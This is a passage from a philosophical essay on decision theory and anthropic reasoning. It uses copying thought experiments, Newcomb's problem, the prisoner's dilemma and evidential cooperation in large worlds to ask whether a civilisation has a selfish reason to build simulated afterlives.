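½ × 2(1 − *x*) − ½*x* = 1 − 3*x*/2

and should buy at any price below 67 pence, just as a thirder would. But suppose she regards the Monday and Tuesday Beauties as two people and wants the highest average gain per person. She expects

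½(1 − *x*) − ½*x* = ½ − *x*

and should buy only below 50 pence, as a halfer would. These two Beauties can agree about every fact of the experiment. They bet differently because they want different things.

Selfishness is harder to define. One commenter on the button game argued that it makes no sense for physically identical people to have different aims. Armstrong compares them to two nationalists from different countries who both believe in "my country, right or wrong". They would describe their preferences in the same words, but they want opposite outcomes. He then distinguishes two kinds of egoist:

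- A *physically selfish* person cares about one particular body. A world in which only her duplicate exists is worth nothing to her.
- A *psychologically selfish* person also cares only about herself when there are several duplicates. But if only one of them exists, she cares about that one, whichever body it has, because it has her mind.

With these definitions, the button game comes out as follows:

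| What the player wants | "Sim" | "Not sim" | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highest total | 201 | 0.9 | "Sim" |
| The highest average | 0.2 | 0.9 | "Not sim" |
| Psychologically selfish | 0.2 | 0.9 | "Not sim" |
| Physically selfish | 0.2 | 0.0009 | "Sim" |

The person in the last row might have any one of 1,001 bodies. If the original presses "not sim", only one of those bodies ever exists. The chance that it is hers is one in 1,001, so the outcome is worth 0.9/1,001 to her. Both of her figures are 1/1,001 of the figures for the person who wants the highest total, so the two always make the same choice.

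Armstrong doubts whether anyone can sensibly reason as if she didn't know whether she existed. In the button game, a physically selfish woman doesn't have to, because on the evening before, when there is only one of her, she would want her body to get 1 rather than 0.9. A commenter reached the same conclusions by asking what makes a later person *you*. If it is psychological continuity, each copy has as good a claim to be your continuation as the original, and you should not press "sim". If it is physical continuity, pressing "sim" makes you less sure of who you are but does you no harm, so you should press it.

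Another commenter asked whether people would still press "sim" if the copies received a horrible punishment instead of a small reward. Suppose each copy gets −100 for "sim" and −101 for "not sim". "Sim" still dominates, and the original still gains 0.1. But the total payoff is now almost −100,000, and a player who presses "sim" should expect about −100. Most people would surely hesitate, partly out of concern for the copies and partly from fear of being one. By stipulation, the players don't care about the copies, so their only reason to hesitate is the fear of being one, and under causal decision theory they should still press "sim".

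An egoist who can change her own aims has a reason to do so before anyone copies her. In an example from the thread, someone called D wants to be king of the universe. His copy would want to be king too, so before he steps into the copying machine he should replace "I want to be king" with "I want D to be king". Then the copy will help him. But if he steps out as the copy, his last free choice will have been to help someone else become king. Armstrong concludes that selfishness is not a stable concept, because people who can redefine it will want to.

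### Copies who are better off

Becoming less sure that you are the original is bad news in the button game, but a reader of *Newcomb, Bostrom, Calvin* imagined a case where it is good news. A man in the future, with a great deal of computing power, will lose his job tomorrow unless a quantum event with a probability of one in 1,000 saves him. So he decides to run millions of simulations of the world in which he is in his present state and the event happens. He reasons that he is almost certainly in one of them. If he runs a million, his estimated chance of losing his job falls from 99.9% to about one in a million.

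The man at the base level is still 99.9% likely to lose his job. The plan just adds a million other people who keep theirs. Whether it is worth carrying out depends on whether he cares about them or counts them as himself. The plan is also hard to stick to, because if he puts off running the simulations until tomorrow and finds himself out of work, he knows he is the original and no longer has a selfish reason to run them.

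Eliezer Yudkowsky described a stranger version in *The Anthropic Trilemma* (2009). A man who exists as a computer program buys a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-billion chance of winning. A quantum event decides the draw, so on the many-worlds view of physics, some branch of the world contains a winner. He suspends himself before the draw and sets his computer to make a trillion copies of him if he wins, wake them all for ten seconds, and then merge them into one. If he loses, the computer just wakes him.

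Suppose that each copy adds as much experience as the original had. The winning branch starts with a billionth of the weight, and the trillion copies raise that to 1,000, compared with about one for the losing branch. He should then be about 99.9% confident that he will wake up to see he has won. Ten seconds later the copies have merged and he presumably keeps the prize, so he seems to have won the lottery by using a little spare computing power.

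Yudkowsky found every way out of this unattractive:

- One can accept that the trick works, and that people could steer their own futures by a power that nobody else could ever detect.
- One can say, as Bostrom suggested to him, that the man should expect to have won after five seconds and to have lost after fifteen. But someone who has won after five seconds will still have won after fifteen, so these expectations break the ordinary rule for combining probabilities.
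- One can deny that there is any fact about which future person he will be. Then a selfish man could step off a cliff without worrying, because somebody else would hit the ground.
- One can deny that extra copies add extra experience. But the trick might still work if the copies saw slightly different things and forgot them before merging.

He also noticed that quantum branching avoids the problem. When a quantum system splits, its branches share the weight it already had, so the man would gain nothing by splitting on purpose. He could not see how to get a similar rule for copying programs.

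Whichever answer is right, the trick still leaves a rich man in only one branch in a billion. Anyone who checked the lottery player's bank account the next day would be no more likely to find the winnings than with any other ticket holder. The man with the doomed job at least creates people who go on living with their jobs, while the lottery player's extra copies celebrate for ten seconds and then merge.

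A commenter on *The Anthropic Trilemma* raised a harder case. Suppose you face torture in an hour. Should you spend the hour making as many copies of yourself as possible, none of whom will be tortured? With 999 copies, you could tell yourself that you had a 99.9% chance of escaping, but one person would still suffer the same torture for just as long.

The commenter thought that updateless decision theory, one of the policy-level theories, would avoid such puzzles, because a person using it chooses the rule with the best overall results without considering which copy they are likely to be. But that person has to know how good those results are, and most of what we want for ourselves depends on what we expect to experience. Nobody knows how to turn "I don't want to be tortured" into a preference about a world with a thousand copies of me in it. The commenter spent some years trying to find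 a way to calculate probabilities for such expectations, and eventually concluded that they should play no part in the decisions of people who can copy and merge themselves.

### Good signs without causes

A plan can change what people expect without making copies of anyone. In *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, Bostrom (2001) imagines an all-powerful world government in 2100, called UN++. Astronomers warn of a series of nearby gamma-ray bursts, each with a 90% chance of happening. The bursts would damage human settlements but not destroy them. UN++ resolves that for each burst that happens, it will build enough space colonies to multiply the total number of humans who ever live by a large factor. It then expects the bursts not to happen.

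The reasoning assumes that each of us should think of herself as a random sample from all the people who ever live. In the case of a single burst and a factor of 1,000, there will be 1,000 times as many people if the burst happens, so a random person would be 1,000 times less likely to live as early as 2100. This changes the odds of a burst from nine to one in favour to nine to 1,000, a probability of slightly under 1%. The resolution passed by the members of UN++ therefore seems to have protected humanity from an astronomical event.

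Bostrom argues that the resolution would be a sign of safety but not a cause of it, just as a falling barometer is a sign of rain but doesn't cause it. He makes the point with a similar story in which Adam, one of the only two people alive, resolves to have a child, which would lead to billions of descendants, unless a wounded deer limps past his cave. On the same assumption, Adam should confidently expect the deer. But a non-human observer who knew the same facts would still put the deer's chance of appearing at the usual one in 10,000. If we look back at an Adam who never tried this, we should think that no deer would have come if he had, even though he could have been perfectly rational to expect one.

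Bostrom thinks that non-causal decision theories would recommend that UN++ pass the resolution if the bursts are bad enough. Causal decision theory would reject it, unless one defines causation so loosely that a long enough run of lucky coincidences counts as causation. In that case, the members of UN++ would have to guess whether they had the power to stop the bursts, and their best evidence would be whether they were about to use it, so they would end up choosing whatever they first guessed they would choose.

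UN++ has weaker grounds for confidence than the button player. The woman who presses "sim" knows how many players there are, so halfers and thirders can agree that she is probably a copy. UN++ doesn't know how many people there will be, and halfers and thirders disagree about such cases. Thirders give more weight to possible worlds that contain more people. This extra weight exactly cancels the effect of living unusually early, so a thirder in UN++ would still give each burst a 90% probability.

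### Can a copy change her own fate?

The commenter on *Newcomb, Bostrom, Calvin* who held that all our copies decide alike thought this gave us real influence over our situation. He argued that if we later create simulations of our past selves, then we are already those simulations. No copy can change whether she herself is simulated, but together the copies decide how many simulated copies there are, and so how likely each is to be simulated.

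The sceptic in the same thread replied that being unsure whether our world is simulated does not let us change whether it is. He added that imperfect copies might not decide as the original did. The commenter answered that they only needed to agree on large questions, such as whether to support building the simulations. The copies in the button game are identical by construction, so this doubt does not apply there, but the sceptic's main point still holds. When the original presses "sim", the simulated share of players rises from zero to 1,000 in 1,001 because 1,000 new players are created. Similarly, a hospital could raise the share of its patients who are healthy by admitting a thousand healthy people, without curing any of the sick.

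Changing what someone expects can still have large effects if he acts on the expectation. Elga admits he is uncomfortable that, by his own argument, Dr. Evil could protect himself in advance by filling his station with hundreds of brains in vats, with experiences like his, and arranging for them to be tortured if they ever surrendered. When the message from the Philosophy Defense Force arrived, he would conclude that he was probably one of these brains and refuse to surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of brains of its own, and Dr. Evil with millions. The extra brains might determine whether he destroyed the Earth, even though they would not change who he was or what the Force could do to him.

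The simulation policy is meant to help people who would otherwise be badly off, so a fairer test is a version of the button game in which the copies do well. Suppose that pressing "sim" costs every player 0.1, although only the original's button creates anyone. The original's life is worth 1 before the cost, and each copy's is worth 10:

| | Presses "sim" | Presses "not sim" |
|---|---|---|
| The original | 0.9 | 1 |
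| Each copy | 9.9 | 10 |

Now "not sim" dominates, since every player keeps 0.1 by pressing it. But if they all press "sim", each should expect about 9.9, whereas if the original presses "not sim", she gets 1 and nobody else exists. Causal decision theory recommends "not sim", and evidential decision theory recommends "sim". Someone who wants the highest total or average should also want everyone to press "sim", and so should a psychologically selfish person.

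For a physically selfish woman, the best choice depends on when she makes it. The evening before, she knows which body is hers and that it would lose 0.1 and gain nothing if she pressed "sim", so she would want to bind herself to press "not sim". Once the game has begun, her body may be one that exists only because the original pressed "sim", and under Armstrong's method she should now press it too. His principle that people can commit their later selves to a decision does not resolve this, because he exempts later selves with different preferences, and selfish copies have different preferences.

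So a simulation policy can work among exact copies, in the sense that a copy gets a good life because someone with her mind was willing to give something up for it. But the original loses 0.1 and gets nothing back. If she knows she is the original, she can justify this only by caring about the copies or by counting their lives as her own. If she doesn't know, she may think it worth losing that much to learn that she is probably a copy.

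## Why the policy looks like a prisoner's dilemma

Unlike the woman at the two buttons, who knows that her copies think as she does, a civilisation that builds afterlives for strangers does not know whether its own simulators, if it has any, think as it does. A commenter under *Newcomb, Bostrom, Calvin* therefore called the argument a familiar mistake, like cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma and hoping that superrationality would make the other player cooperate too, which the commenter said doesn't work. The commenter added that many people on the forum confuse Newcomb's problem, an unusual decision problem with a single player, with the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a competitive game.

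Superrationality is Douglas Hofstadter's idea that people who reason alike should cooperate because they will all reach the same answer. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) gives a version in which you should cooperate with a sufficiently similar opponent to make it more likely that the opponent cooperates too. The commenter's "doesn't work" could mean that your cooperating has no effect on the other player, which is true and which evidential decision theorists accept. It could also mean that your cooperating is not good evidence about the other player, and whether that is true depends on who the other player is.

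Most specialists would side with the commenter. In *The Prisoner's Dilemma*, a review of a 2015 essay collection of the same name, Schmidt-Petri observes that game theorists almost always recommend defecting when the game is played once, while some philosophers hope to show that cooperating can be rational.

The post's author was not sure that the question was settled, but said most of the argument didn't depend on it. The practical claim did, and there the author suggested that cooperating might be worth trying as a gamble, since the reward could be huge and cooperators would give up fairly little. The author did not present this part as especially strong, and admitted that game theorists would have more objections to it.

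### How good the odds have to be

Nobody in the thread worked out when the gamble would be a good one. The following model is only an illustration, with invented figures. A civilisation loses *c* by building afterlives and gains *b* if it has an afterlife itself. Let A be the proposition "I am in a simulation with an afterlife", where "I" is the civilisation deciding.

Under causal decision theory, the probability of A is the same whatever the civilisation does. It expects *b* × P(A) − *c* if it builds and *b* × P(A) if it doesn't. Building leaves it worse off by *c*, however large *b* is, so it never builds for its own benefit.

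Under evidential decision theory, the civilisation compares *b* × P(A given I build) − *c* with *b* × P(A given I do not), and it should build only if

P(A given I build) − P(A given I do not) > *c*/*b*

The left side is the correlation between our choice and our simulators' generosity, and the right side is the cost as a fraction of the prize. If our choice is no evidence about A, the left side is zero and no prize is large enough.

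To put a number on the left side, suppose that every unsimulated civilisation that builds creates 10 worlds with afterlives, each as populous as its own, and that nobody runs simulations of any other kind. Let *q* be the share of unsimulated civilisations that build. For every 1,000 unsimulated civilisations there are then 10,000*q* simulated ones, so

P(A) = 10*q* / (1 + 10*q*)

Suppose also that simulated civilisations decide to build as often as unsimulated ones and give up as much to do so, but that their simulators always stop the new worlds from running. This keeps the arithmetic simple and means that deciding to build is not evidence of being unsimulated, although it could be in Thomas's tree of worlds.

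With *b* = 100 and *c* = 1, building has to raise P(A) by more than 0.01. Here are three cases:

| Estimate of *q* if I do not build | Estimate of *q* if I build | P(A) if I do not build | P(A) if I build | Rise in P(A) | EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.500 | 0.524 | 0.024 | Building |
| 0.001 | 0.0011 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.001 | Not building |
| 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.900 | 0.901 | 0.001 | Not building |

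In the top row, the civilisation gives up 1 for good news worth about 2.4. In the middle row, building also raises the estimate of *q* by a tenth, but the estimate starts at almost zero, so the increase is worth only 0.1. In the bottom row, nearly every civilisation builds, so this one probably has an afterlife already and learns little by building.

So a selfish evidential decision theorist has most reason to build when afterlives are neither very rare nor almost universal. If doing so always raised the estimate of *q* by a tenth, building would be worthwhile for starting estimates between about 1.3% and 70%.

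This range depends on the number of worlds per builder. If each builder created 1,000 worlds instead of 10, the civilisation in the middle row would start with a P(A) of one half, and building would be as good a bet as in the top row. But with a million worlds per builder, its P(A) would already be 99.9%, and building could hardly raise it. The large numbers of simulations in Bostrom's simulation argument can therefore weaken the selfish reason to build more.

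These results depend on using a single best estimate of *q*. Someone who is unsure whether civilisations like ours *ever* build afterlives may learn much more by seeing her own civilisation build one. In the earlier two-hypothesis example, which assumed strong evidence, building raised the chance of an afterlife by far more than the 0.01 required here.

The author's gamble amounts to making *b* very large. In the middle row, a prize worth a little over 1,000 times the cost would be enough, and trillions of happy lifetimes could well be worth that. But a large prize also magnifies the effect of a correlation in the wrong direction. If simulated civilisations were slightly less likely than unsimulated ones to get as far as building, then building could be evidence against A, and a larger prize would make that news worse. We don't know the direction of such tiny correlations.

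The gamble was also meant for people who mostly accept causal decision theory but have some doubts. One simple way for them to decide is to weight each theory's verdict by their confidence in it. A person who gives evidential decision theory a weight of *w* should then build only if *w* × *b* × (the rise in P(A)) is greater than *c*. In the top row, *w* would have to be more than 42%. Someone who gave evidential decision theory a weight of only 1% would need a prize of about 4,200 instead of 100.

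### Where the comparison fits

Now suppose that all other civilisations make the same choice as one another. If they all build, ten out of every eleven civilisations are simulated and have an afterlife. A civilisation that doesn't know which kind it is expects 100 × 10/11, or about 90.9, before subtracting any cost of its own:

| | All the others build | None of the others build |
|---|---|---|
| I build | 89.9 | −1 |
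| I do not build | 90.9 | 0 |

Not building is better by 1 in both columns, so it dominates. But 89.9 is much better than 0, so a civilisation that doesn't know its place should prefer a universe where everyone builds to one where nobody does. This is the pattern of the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* credits Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher with devising such puzzles in 1950 for the RAND Corporation's research on game theory. Albert Tucker added the story about prison sentences to explain them to psychologists.

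The commenter was therefore right about the temptation to defect. We could enjoy whatever our simulators have arranged for us without building any simulations ourselves, and so could every other civilisation.

### Benefits only pass downward

In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, however, the players benefit each other. Simulators can provide an afterlife for the people they simulate, but those people cannot provide one for their simulators. If we provide one, it benefits the people one level below us. The post's author saw this as a kind of golden rule, in which you do for the simulation below you what you would like the simulation above to do for you.

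Imagine a mountain hut where each party of climbers is supposed to chop firewood for the next. A party can't open the door and see whether the previous party left any wood until it has decided whether to chop. The previous party is already back in the valley, so nothing the new arrivals do will make it warmer or colder, and they can save an hour's work by not chopping. If every party chops nothing for these reasons, they will all be cold.

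The previous party had its own decision to make, and its comfort depended on the party before it, so it is not the new party's opponent. Our simulators would be in the same position. Whether we build doesn't affect their welfare, and if they faced a dilemma at all, it concerned simulators of their own. The two-by-two table obscures this by treating "the others" as one player whose choice affects me and whose welfare depends on my choice.

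The people at the start of the chain also do badly. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, both players are better off if they both cooperate than if they both defect. But if every civilisation builds, each unsimulated one gives up 1 and gets nothing, so it would be better off if nobody built. Only the simulated civilisations benefit, and they would not have existed otherwise. The figure of 89.9 is an average over a population most of which the policy creates, as in the version of the button game where the copies live well. A commenter who expected people to create simulated heavens thought it would be bad luck to be an original, because originals would get no heaven.

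The one-way flow also removes the best-known reason for selfish people to cooperate, which is that they expect to meet again. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used this to explain why enemy soldiers in the trenches of the First World War sometimes stopped shooting at each other during lunch. Each side could return the other's restraint the next day, or retaliate if there was none. Robert Northcott and Anna Alexandrova dispute this explanation in an essay that Schmidt-Petri reviews, because it doesn't account for details such as why élite units failed to make these truces. Whether or not Axelrod was right, we can't return our simulators' restraint or retaliate against them. They could reward or punish us if they were watching, but that would be a different game.

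None of this defeats the evidential case. In *Invitation to comment on a draft on multiverse-wide cooperation*, a forum post about his paper, Oesterheld argues that cooperation of this kind requires no reciprocity. Even if someone is certain that a person she helps can never help her in return, she may still have a reason to help, because this makes it more likely that *others* who are in a similar position towards her and think about it in a similar way will help her. Nobody needs to check afterwards that the others did their part, because it is enough to know beforehand that they reason similarly.

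This fits the simulation policy closely. The people we simulate can't repay us, but our simulators are in the same position towards us as we would be towards the people we simulate. However, the policy relies entirely on our simulators reasoning similarly to us. Two traders who think differently may still cooperate because each wants the other's business next year, but we and our simulators have no such incentive.

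### Lewis's argument that the two problems are one

The commenter also complained that people confuse Newcomb's problem with the prisoner's dilemma. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, David Lewis (1979) argues that they are the same because a prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner.

He first changes the prisoners' payoffs to match. Each prisoner may take $1,000 or leave it, and each receives $1,000,000 if the other leaves theirs. Three things are then true of my situation:

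1. I can take $1,000 or leave it.
2. I may also receive $1,000,000, but nothing I do now affects whether I will.
3. I will receive the $1,000,000 if and only if you leave your $1,000.

In Newcomb's problem, the first two conditions are the same. The third is that I will receive the million if and only if someone predicts that I will leave my thousand.

Lewis closes the gap between Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma by removing the inessential parts of Newcomb's problem. The prediction doesn't have to come before my choice, as long as my choice can't affect it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, as long as the million depends on some process whose outcome could support one. The best process of this kind is a simulation, which puts a replica of me in a replica of my situation to see whether it takes the thousand. Some replicas are better than others, and the easiest one to find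 is another person in the same predicament, who in the prisoner's dilemma is the other prisoner.

Lewis shows that it hardly matters if you are a poor replica of me. He averages the probability that the process predicts correctly given that I take the thousand and the probability that it does so given that I leave it. If *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million, evidential reasoning favours leaving the thousand whenever this average is above (1 + *r*)/2. With these payoffs and money valued at face value, the threshold is 0.5005, so the process only has to predict slightly better than chance.

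This is the same condition as in the model of the simulation policy. If the average reliability is *R*, leaving the thousand raises the probability of the million by 2*R* − 1. That increase has to be more than *r*, which corresponds to *c*/*b*. With a cost of 1 and a prize of 100, the average reliability has to be above 0.505. It is about 0.512 in the top row of the earlier table and 0.5005 in the middle row. The condition is much harder to meet when the prize is only slightly larger than the cost. In *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, Badici (2023) gives a version with $1,000 in the transparent box and $1,100 at stake in the other, where the prediction has to be more than 95.45% reliable.

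The simulation policy also meets Lewis's three conditions. I can spend *c* or keep it. I may also have an afterlife, but nothing I do affects whether I will. I will have one if and only if my simulators chose to provide it. If their choice is any guide at all to mine, I face a Newcomb problem. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, though, what the other party receives doesn't depend on my choice. Instead, each civilisation in a chain of simulations faces its own Newcomb problem, and its choice determines what the next level down receives.

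Lewis's argument doesn't make building rational. He was a two-boxer, and held that a prisoner should defect even if she were certain the other would choose as she did, because defecting would still leave her $1,000 better off. The philosopher John Leslie (1991) makes similar points but reaches the opposite conclusion. He imagines someone with an exact double in the other half of the universe. If she wants a bird killed over there, she only has to throw a stone in her own half, because her double is bound to throw one too. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" and thinks it works as well as real causation for getting things done. But his example requires an exact double, and a civilisation one level up is not one.

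Lewis also notes that if the other prisoner is too unlike me to meet even the low standard of reliability, the theories agree that everyone should defect. A critic who thinks that our simulators' choices have nothing to do with ours can therefore reject the policy without taking a side on Newcomb's problem.

### Is the policy a game at all?

José Luis Bermúdez has made the best-known objection to Lewis. As Badici sets it out, the prisoner's dilemma can be a Newcomb problem only if the prisoners are highly confident that they are alike. But then neither can take seriously the two outcomes in which they choose differently. A prisoner's dilemma has four possible outcomes, so a player who thinks only two can happen is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma.

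Badici replies that Lewis never required such confidence. At a reliability of 0.5005, all four outcomes could easily occur. Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, also defends Lewis's position against Bermúdez. Schmidt-Petri instead argues that most people think rational players of a one-off prisoner's dilemma will certainly both defect, which leaves only one outcome they can reach, yet nobody concludes that it isn't a game.

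Badici's reply is convincing, especially for the simulation policy. We could easily build the simulations even if our simulators provided no afterlife, or refuse to even if they did. Bermúdez's objection would matter more for exact copies, who can't choose differently from each other, as in the button game.

Bermúdez's second objection is close to what the commenter said in the thread. In a *strategic* choice, what is rational for each player depends partly on what the others will choose, and their choices depend partly on what is rational for that player. In a *parametric* choice, one person decides and everything else is part of the circumstances. He thinks the prisoner's dilemma is strategic and Newcomb's problem is parametric, because the predictor already knows what the player will do, makes no real choice, and doesn't care which outcome occurs.

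Badici disputes all three points. Even a reliable predictor can be wrong, so it doesn't necessarily know what the player will do. It could have predicted otherwise, and the player's choice doesn't cause its prediction. It also has a sort of preference, since it would rather be right than wrong. That last point seems strained when applied to Lewis's stripped-down version, in which no predictor has to exist and a machine could put the money in the box.

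But suppose Bermúdez and the commenter are right that the two problems differ in kind. The simulation policy then belongs with Newcomb's problem, because our simulators are not choosing a reply to us and receive nothing that depends on our choice. For us, their decision is part of the circumstances, like the contents of the opaque box. So the charge of confusion fails whether or not Lewis is right, since either there is only one problem or the policy should not have been compared with a competitive game.

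That is only a modest success for the policy. In *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, P. A. Woodward (2006) points out that Newcomb's predictor normally has a track record. In Robert Nozick's original version, you know that it has often predicted your choices and those of similar people, and that, as far as you know, it has never been wrong about yours. Woodward argues that the player is facing the last in a long series of Newcomb problems, and that the prisoner's dilemmas of ordinary life, such as trade disputes and price wars, are also repeated. A player who keeps meeting a predictor that does better than chance will generally earn more by leaving the thousand dollars each time.

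This doesn't refute Lewis, who was comparing single plays, but it does show that the simulation policy lacks a track record. A one-boxer trusts the predictor because of all the earlier one-boxers who won a million dollars. No civilisation has ever checked its own choice against its simulators', so we need an argument for the reliability that is stipulated in Newcomb's problem.

The argument also has to show that one civilisation's choice is evidence about another's. Jordan Howard Sobel pointed out in 1985 that a player can be nearly certain that another will make the same choice even when neither choice is evidence about the other. Suppose that 95% of civilisations build afterlives out of kindness, and that their decisions are statistically independent. Two civilisations picked at random will then make the same choice about 90% of the time. But a civilisation that refuses to build is just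 as likely to have generous simulators as one that agrees, so the correlation is zero and a selfish civilisation should refuse.

Badici accepts Sobel's example but denies that it counts against Lewis, because someone is a good replica of me if we reason alike, not just if we are likely to do the same thing. This distinction is crucial for the simulation policy, because evidence that advanced civilisations are generally kind would give us a good reason to hope for an afterlife, but not a selfish reason to build one. We would have a selfish reason only if our simulators' decision were linked to ours closely enough that, if we refused, we should think it less likely that they had agreed.

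## What could make distant choices match

We have a selfish reason to build afterlives only if our decision is linked to our simulators' decision, and the link must be stronger than the ratio of what we would give up to what we would gain. Such a link could exist because our simulators reason exactly or roughly as we do, because the same pressures formed both civilisations, or because one civilisation predicted the other's decision.

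### One right answer

Exact copies choose alike because they go through the same process with the same information. Hofstadter (1985) argued in *Metamagical Themas* that rational strangers will choose alike for much the same reason. If a girl in New Hampshire and a boy in California both divide 507 by 13, they will both get 39, even if they have never heard of each other. A valid argument should likewise convince anyone who can follow it. So if there is a rational choice in a prisoner's dilemma, all rational players will find it, and they will either all cooperate or all defect. Since each player does better if all cooperate than if all defect, Hofstadter concluded that each should cooperate.

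He denied that this involves any strange kind of causation. Suppose other people's answers to the division are in sealed envelopes on your desk. You get 49, so you expect the envelopes to contain 49 too. When you find your mistake and correct your answer to 39, you expect them to contain 39, even though their contents haven't changed.

A causal decision theorist can accept nearly all of this, including that reason gives everyone the same answer, but hold that the answer is to defect. Everyone would be happier if the answer were to cooperate, but that doesn't make it so, just as the children can't change the answer to 507 divided by 13 by preferring a different one. Defecting also leaves a player better off when everyone else has seen the dominance argument and defected. The argument therefore doesn't depend on hoping that the other players will be less clever, which was Hofstadter's reason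 for thinking that the case for defecting undermines itself.

The players must also know that the others are rational, that the others know this about them, and so on. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf, a logician, invented a game in which a little doubt can ruin cooperation. Twenty people sit alone, each with a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Holding back is the better bet only if each of the other nineteen is less than about 11% likely to push. A player who notices a slight doubt about holding back should suspect the same doubt in the others, which gives her more reason to push, so people who think alike can all end up with $100 instead of $1,000. Hofstadter feared that quick thinkers would talk themselves into pushing sooner than slow ones.

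### Twenty letters

In 1983 Hofstadter tried a prisoner's dilemma on twenty of his friends. Each made one choice, which counted as their move against each of the other nineteen. A pair of cooperators got $3 each and a pair of defectors $1 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector got $5 and the cooperator nothing. The possible totals included these:

| | Each cooperator gets | Each defector gets |
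|---|---|---|
| All cooperate | $57 | |
| One defects | $54 | $95 |
| Fourteen defect | $15 | $43 |
| All defect | | $19 |

Hofstadter expected most of them to cooperate, but fourteen defected and six cooperated. David Policansky said he had been given two buttons, one of which always paid more. Sidney Nagel lost sleep over the problem because he wanted to cooperate and couldn't justify it. Chris Morgan cooperated because of a coin toss. The philosopher Daniel Dennett cooperated because he would rather be tricked into buying the Brooklyn Bridge than trick someone else into buying it. Charles Brenner cooperated because he didn't want a magazine to call him a defector. None of the cooperators whose reasons Hofstadter reports gave the superrational argument.

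Scott Buresh came closest to it. He assumed everyone was having the same thoughts he was, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, and predicted that about a third of the players would cooperate, which was almost exactly right. He then calculated that a defector in such a group would earn about three times as much as a cooperator, so he defected.

Buresh was enough like the others to predict how the group would divide, but his own choice wasn't necessarily good evidence about anyone else's. Hofstadter compares such predictions to forecasting an election from a few early results. Two counties with similar voters may produce similar results for decades without influencing each other, but a voter who changes her mind on the way to the polls in one county has little reason to change her forecast for the other. In Hofstadter's game, a defector who had switched to cooperating,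 believing the others were reasoning the same way, would have received $18 instead of $43.

Hofstadter didn't stress in his letter that all the players were highly rational, and he later wished he had. The result is therefore weak evidence about perfect reasoners, but it is a reason not to expect clever people to reach the same answer just because they have read the same instructions.

Some later evidence is more favorable to the idea. Oesterheld cites experiments by Shafir and Tversky in which 97% of players defected when they knew that the other player had defected, and 84% when they knew that the other had cooperated, but only 63% when they didn't know. One would expect this pattern if people treat their own choice as evidence about the other player's choice, since they no longer need that evidence once they know what the other player did. But the same pattern would also be expected if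 people who don't know fail to think through both cases.

Philosophers who have studied these problems don't agree either. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey of around 2,000 philosophers on 100 questions. Among the 1,071 who knew Newcomb's problem well enough to answer, 39% favoured taking two boxes, 31% favoured taking one, and 31% gave another answer, such as being undecided (PhilPeople, *Survey Results*). Specialists agree more, but they favour the causal answer, which is to take two boxes. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a forum post that breaks the answers down by field, reports that 73% of 48 decision theorists chose two boxes and 21% chose one.

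If reason gives a single answer to Newcomb's problem, many careful people have missed it. A civilisation of two-boxers would not build afterlives in the hope of having one. If advanced civilisations divide as those 48 specialists did, only about one in five would act on the argument that is supposed to connect their choice with ours. They may have had much longer to think about the problem and come to agree, but the answer they agreed on could be to take both boxes.

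### Evidential cooperation in large worlds

Oesterheld's version of superrationality applies even to imperfect reasoners and inexact copies. A copy of you that lacks one childhood memory, or reads the instructions in a different typeface, will almost certainly still choose as you do. The link between your choices weakens as the differences accumulate. Oesterheld thinks this link rarely matters between people on Earth, who usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide, but he argues that it could matter a great deal in a very large universe. He called the idea multiverse-wide superrationality; it is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

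The argument starts from the claim that the universe is probably vast or infinite and contains a huge number of civilisations that will never be in contact. Some of them think about problems like the prisoner's dilemma much as we do, but want different things. They also care about what happens in places they can't reach, and can sometimes do a lot for one another's values while giving up little. If we should act on the evidence our own choices provide, then we should help them, because our helping them is evidence that they are helping us.

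Suppose you care only about reducing suffering, and there is hardly any left where you live. You could reduce it a little more, which is worth 1 to you, or help create a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere who value such things. Far away, someone who cares mostly about art lives in a world with plenty of art and a great deal of suffering that she could easily relieve. If you think alike, your decision to promote art is evidence that she will relieve suffering. Oesterheld concludes that each cooperator should stop favouring her own values and work for a weighted sum of all the cooperators' values.

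To take part, an agent must care about the state of the world, not just its own experiences and conduct, and its concern must extend to regions where other cooperators live. Those cooperators must be able to work out what it values. It also needs some power to help them, and the arrangement must leave everyone better off.

The links between civilisations could be very weak and still matter. Suppose this reasoning affects only 0.01% of agents, that this is still a billion agents, and that our cooperating makes each of them one percentage point more likely to cooperate. We should then expect ten million more cooperators. If the agents' decisions are mostly independent of one another, we can be nearly certain that a good number will cooperate, just as someone who draws many times from a box in which one ball in a thousand is blue can be nearly certain of getting some blue ones. Oesterheld points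 out that this is therefore unlike betting on a tiny chance of an enormous prize.

He also considers that some agents may tend to do the opposite of what we do, so that our cooperating is evidence that they defect. This can't be the general rule in a large group, because two agents who both do the opposite of a third do the same as each other.

### Ten civilisations with ten goals

*Babyeater's dilemma*, a LessWrong post by Giles, illustrates the difficulty. Ten civilisations each run one planet and have different goals, and each cares about every planet, including those it will never see. A civilisation scores 10 for each planet run entirely for its own goal, 1 for each run for another goal, and 3 for each run on a compromise. If all ten pursue their own goals, each scores 10 + 9 × 1 = 19. If they all compromise, each scores 10 × 3 = 30. But whatever the others do, a civilisation gains 7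 by switching its own planet from the compromise to its own goal.

Some commenters replied that our choice has no effect on what the aliens choose, so we should pursue our own goal. This is the causal decision theorist's objection again, and it won't persuade an evidential decision theorist.

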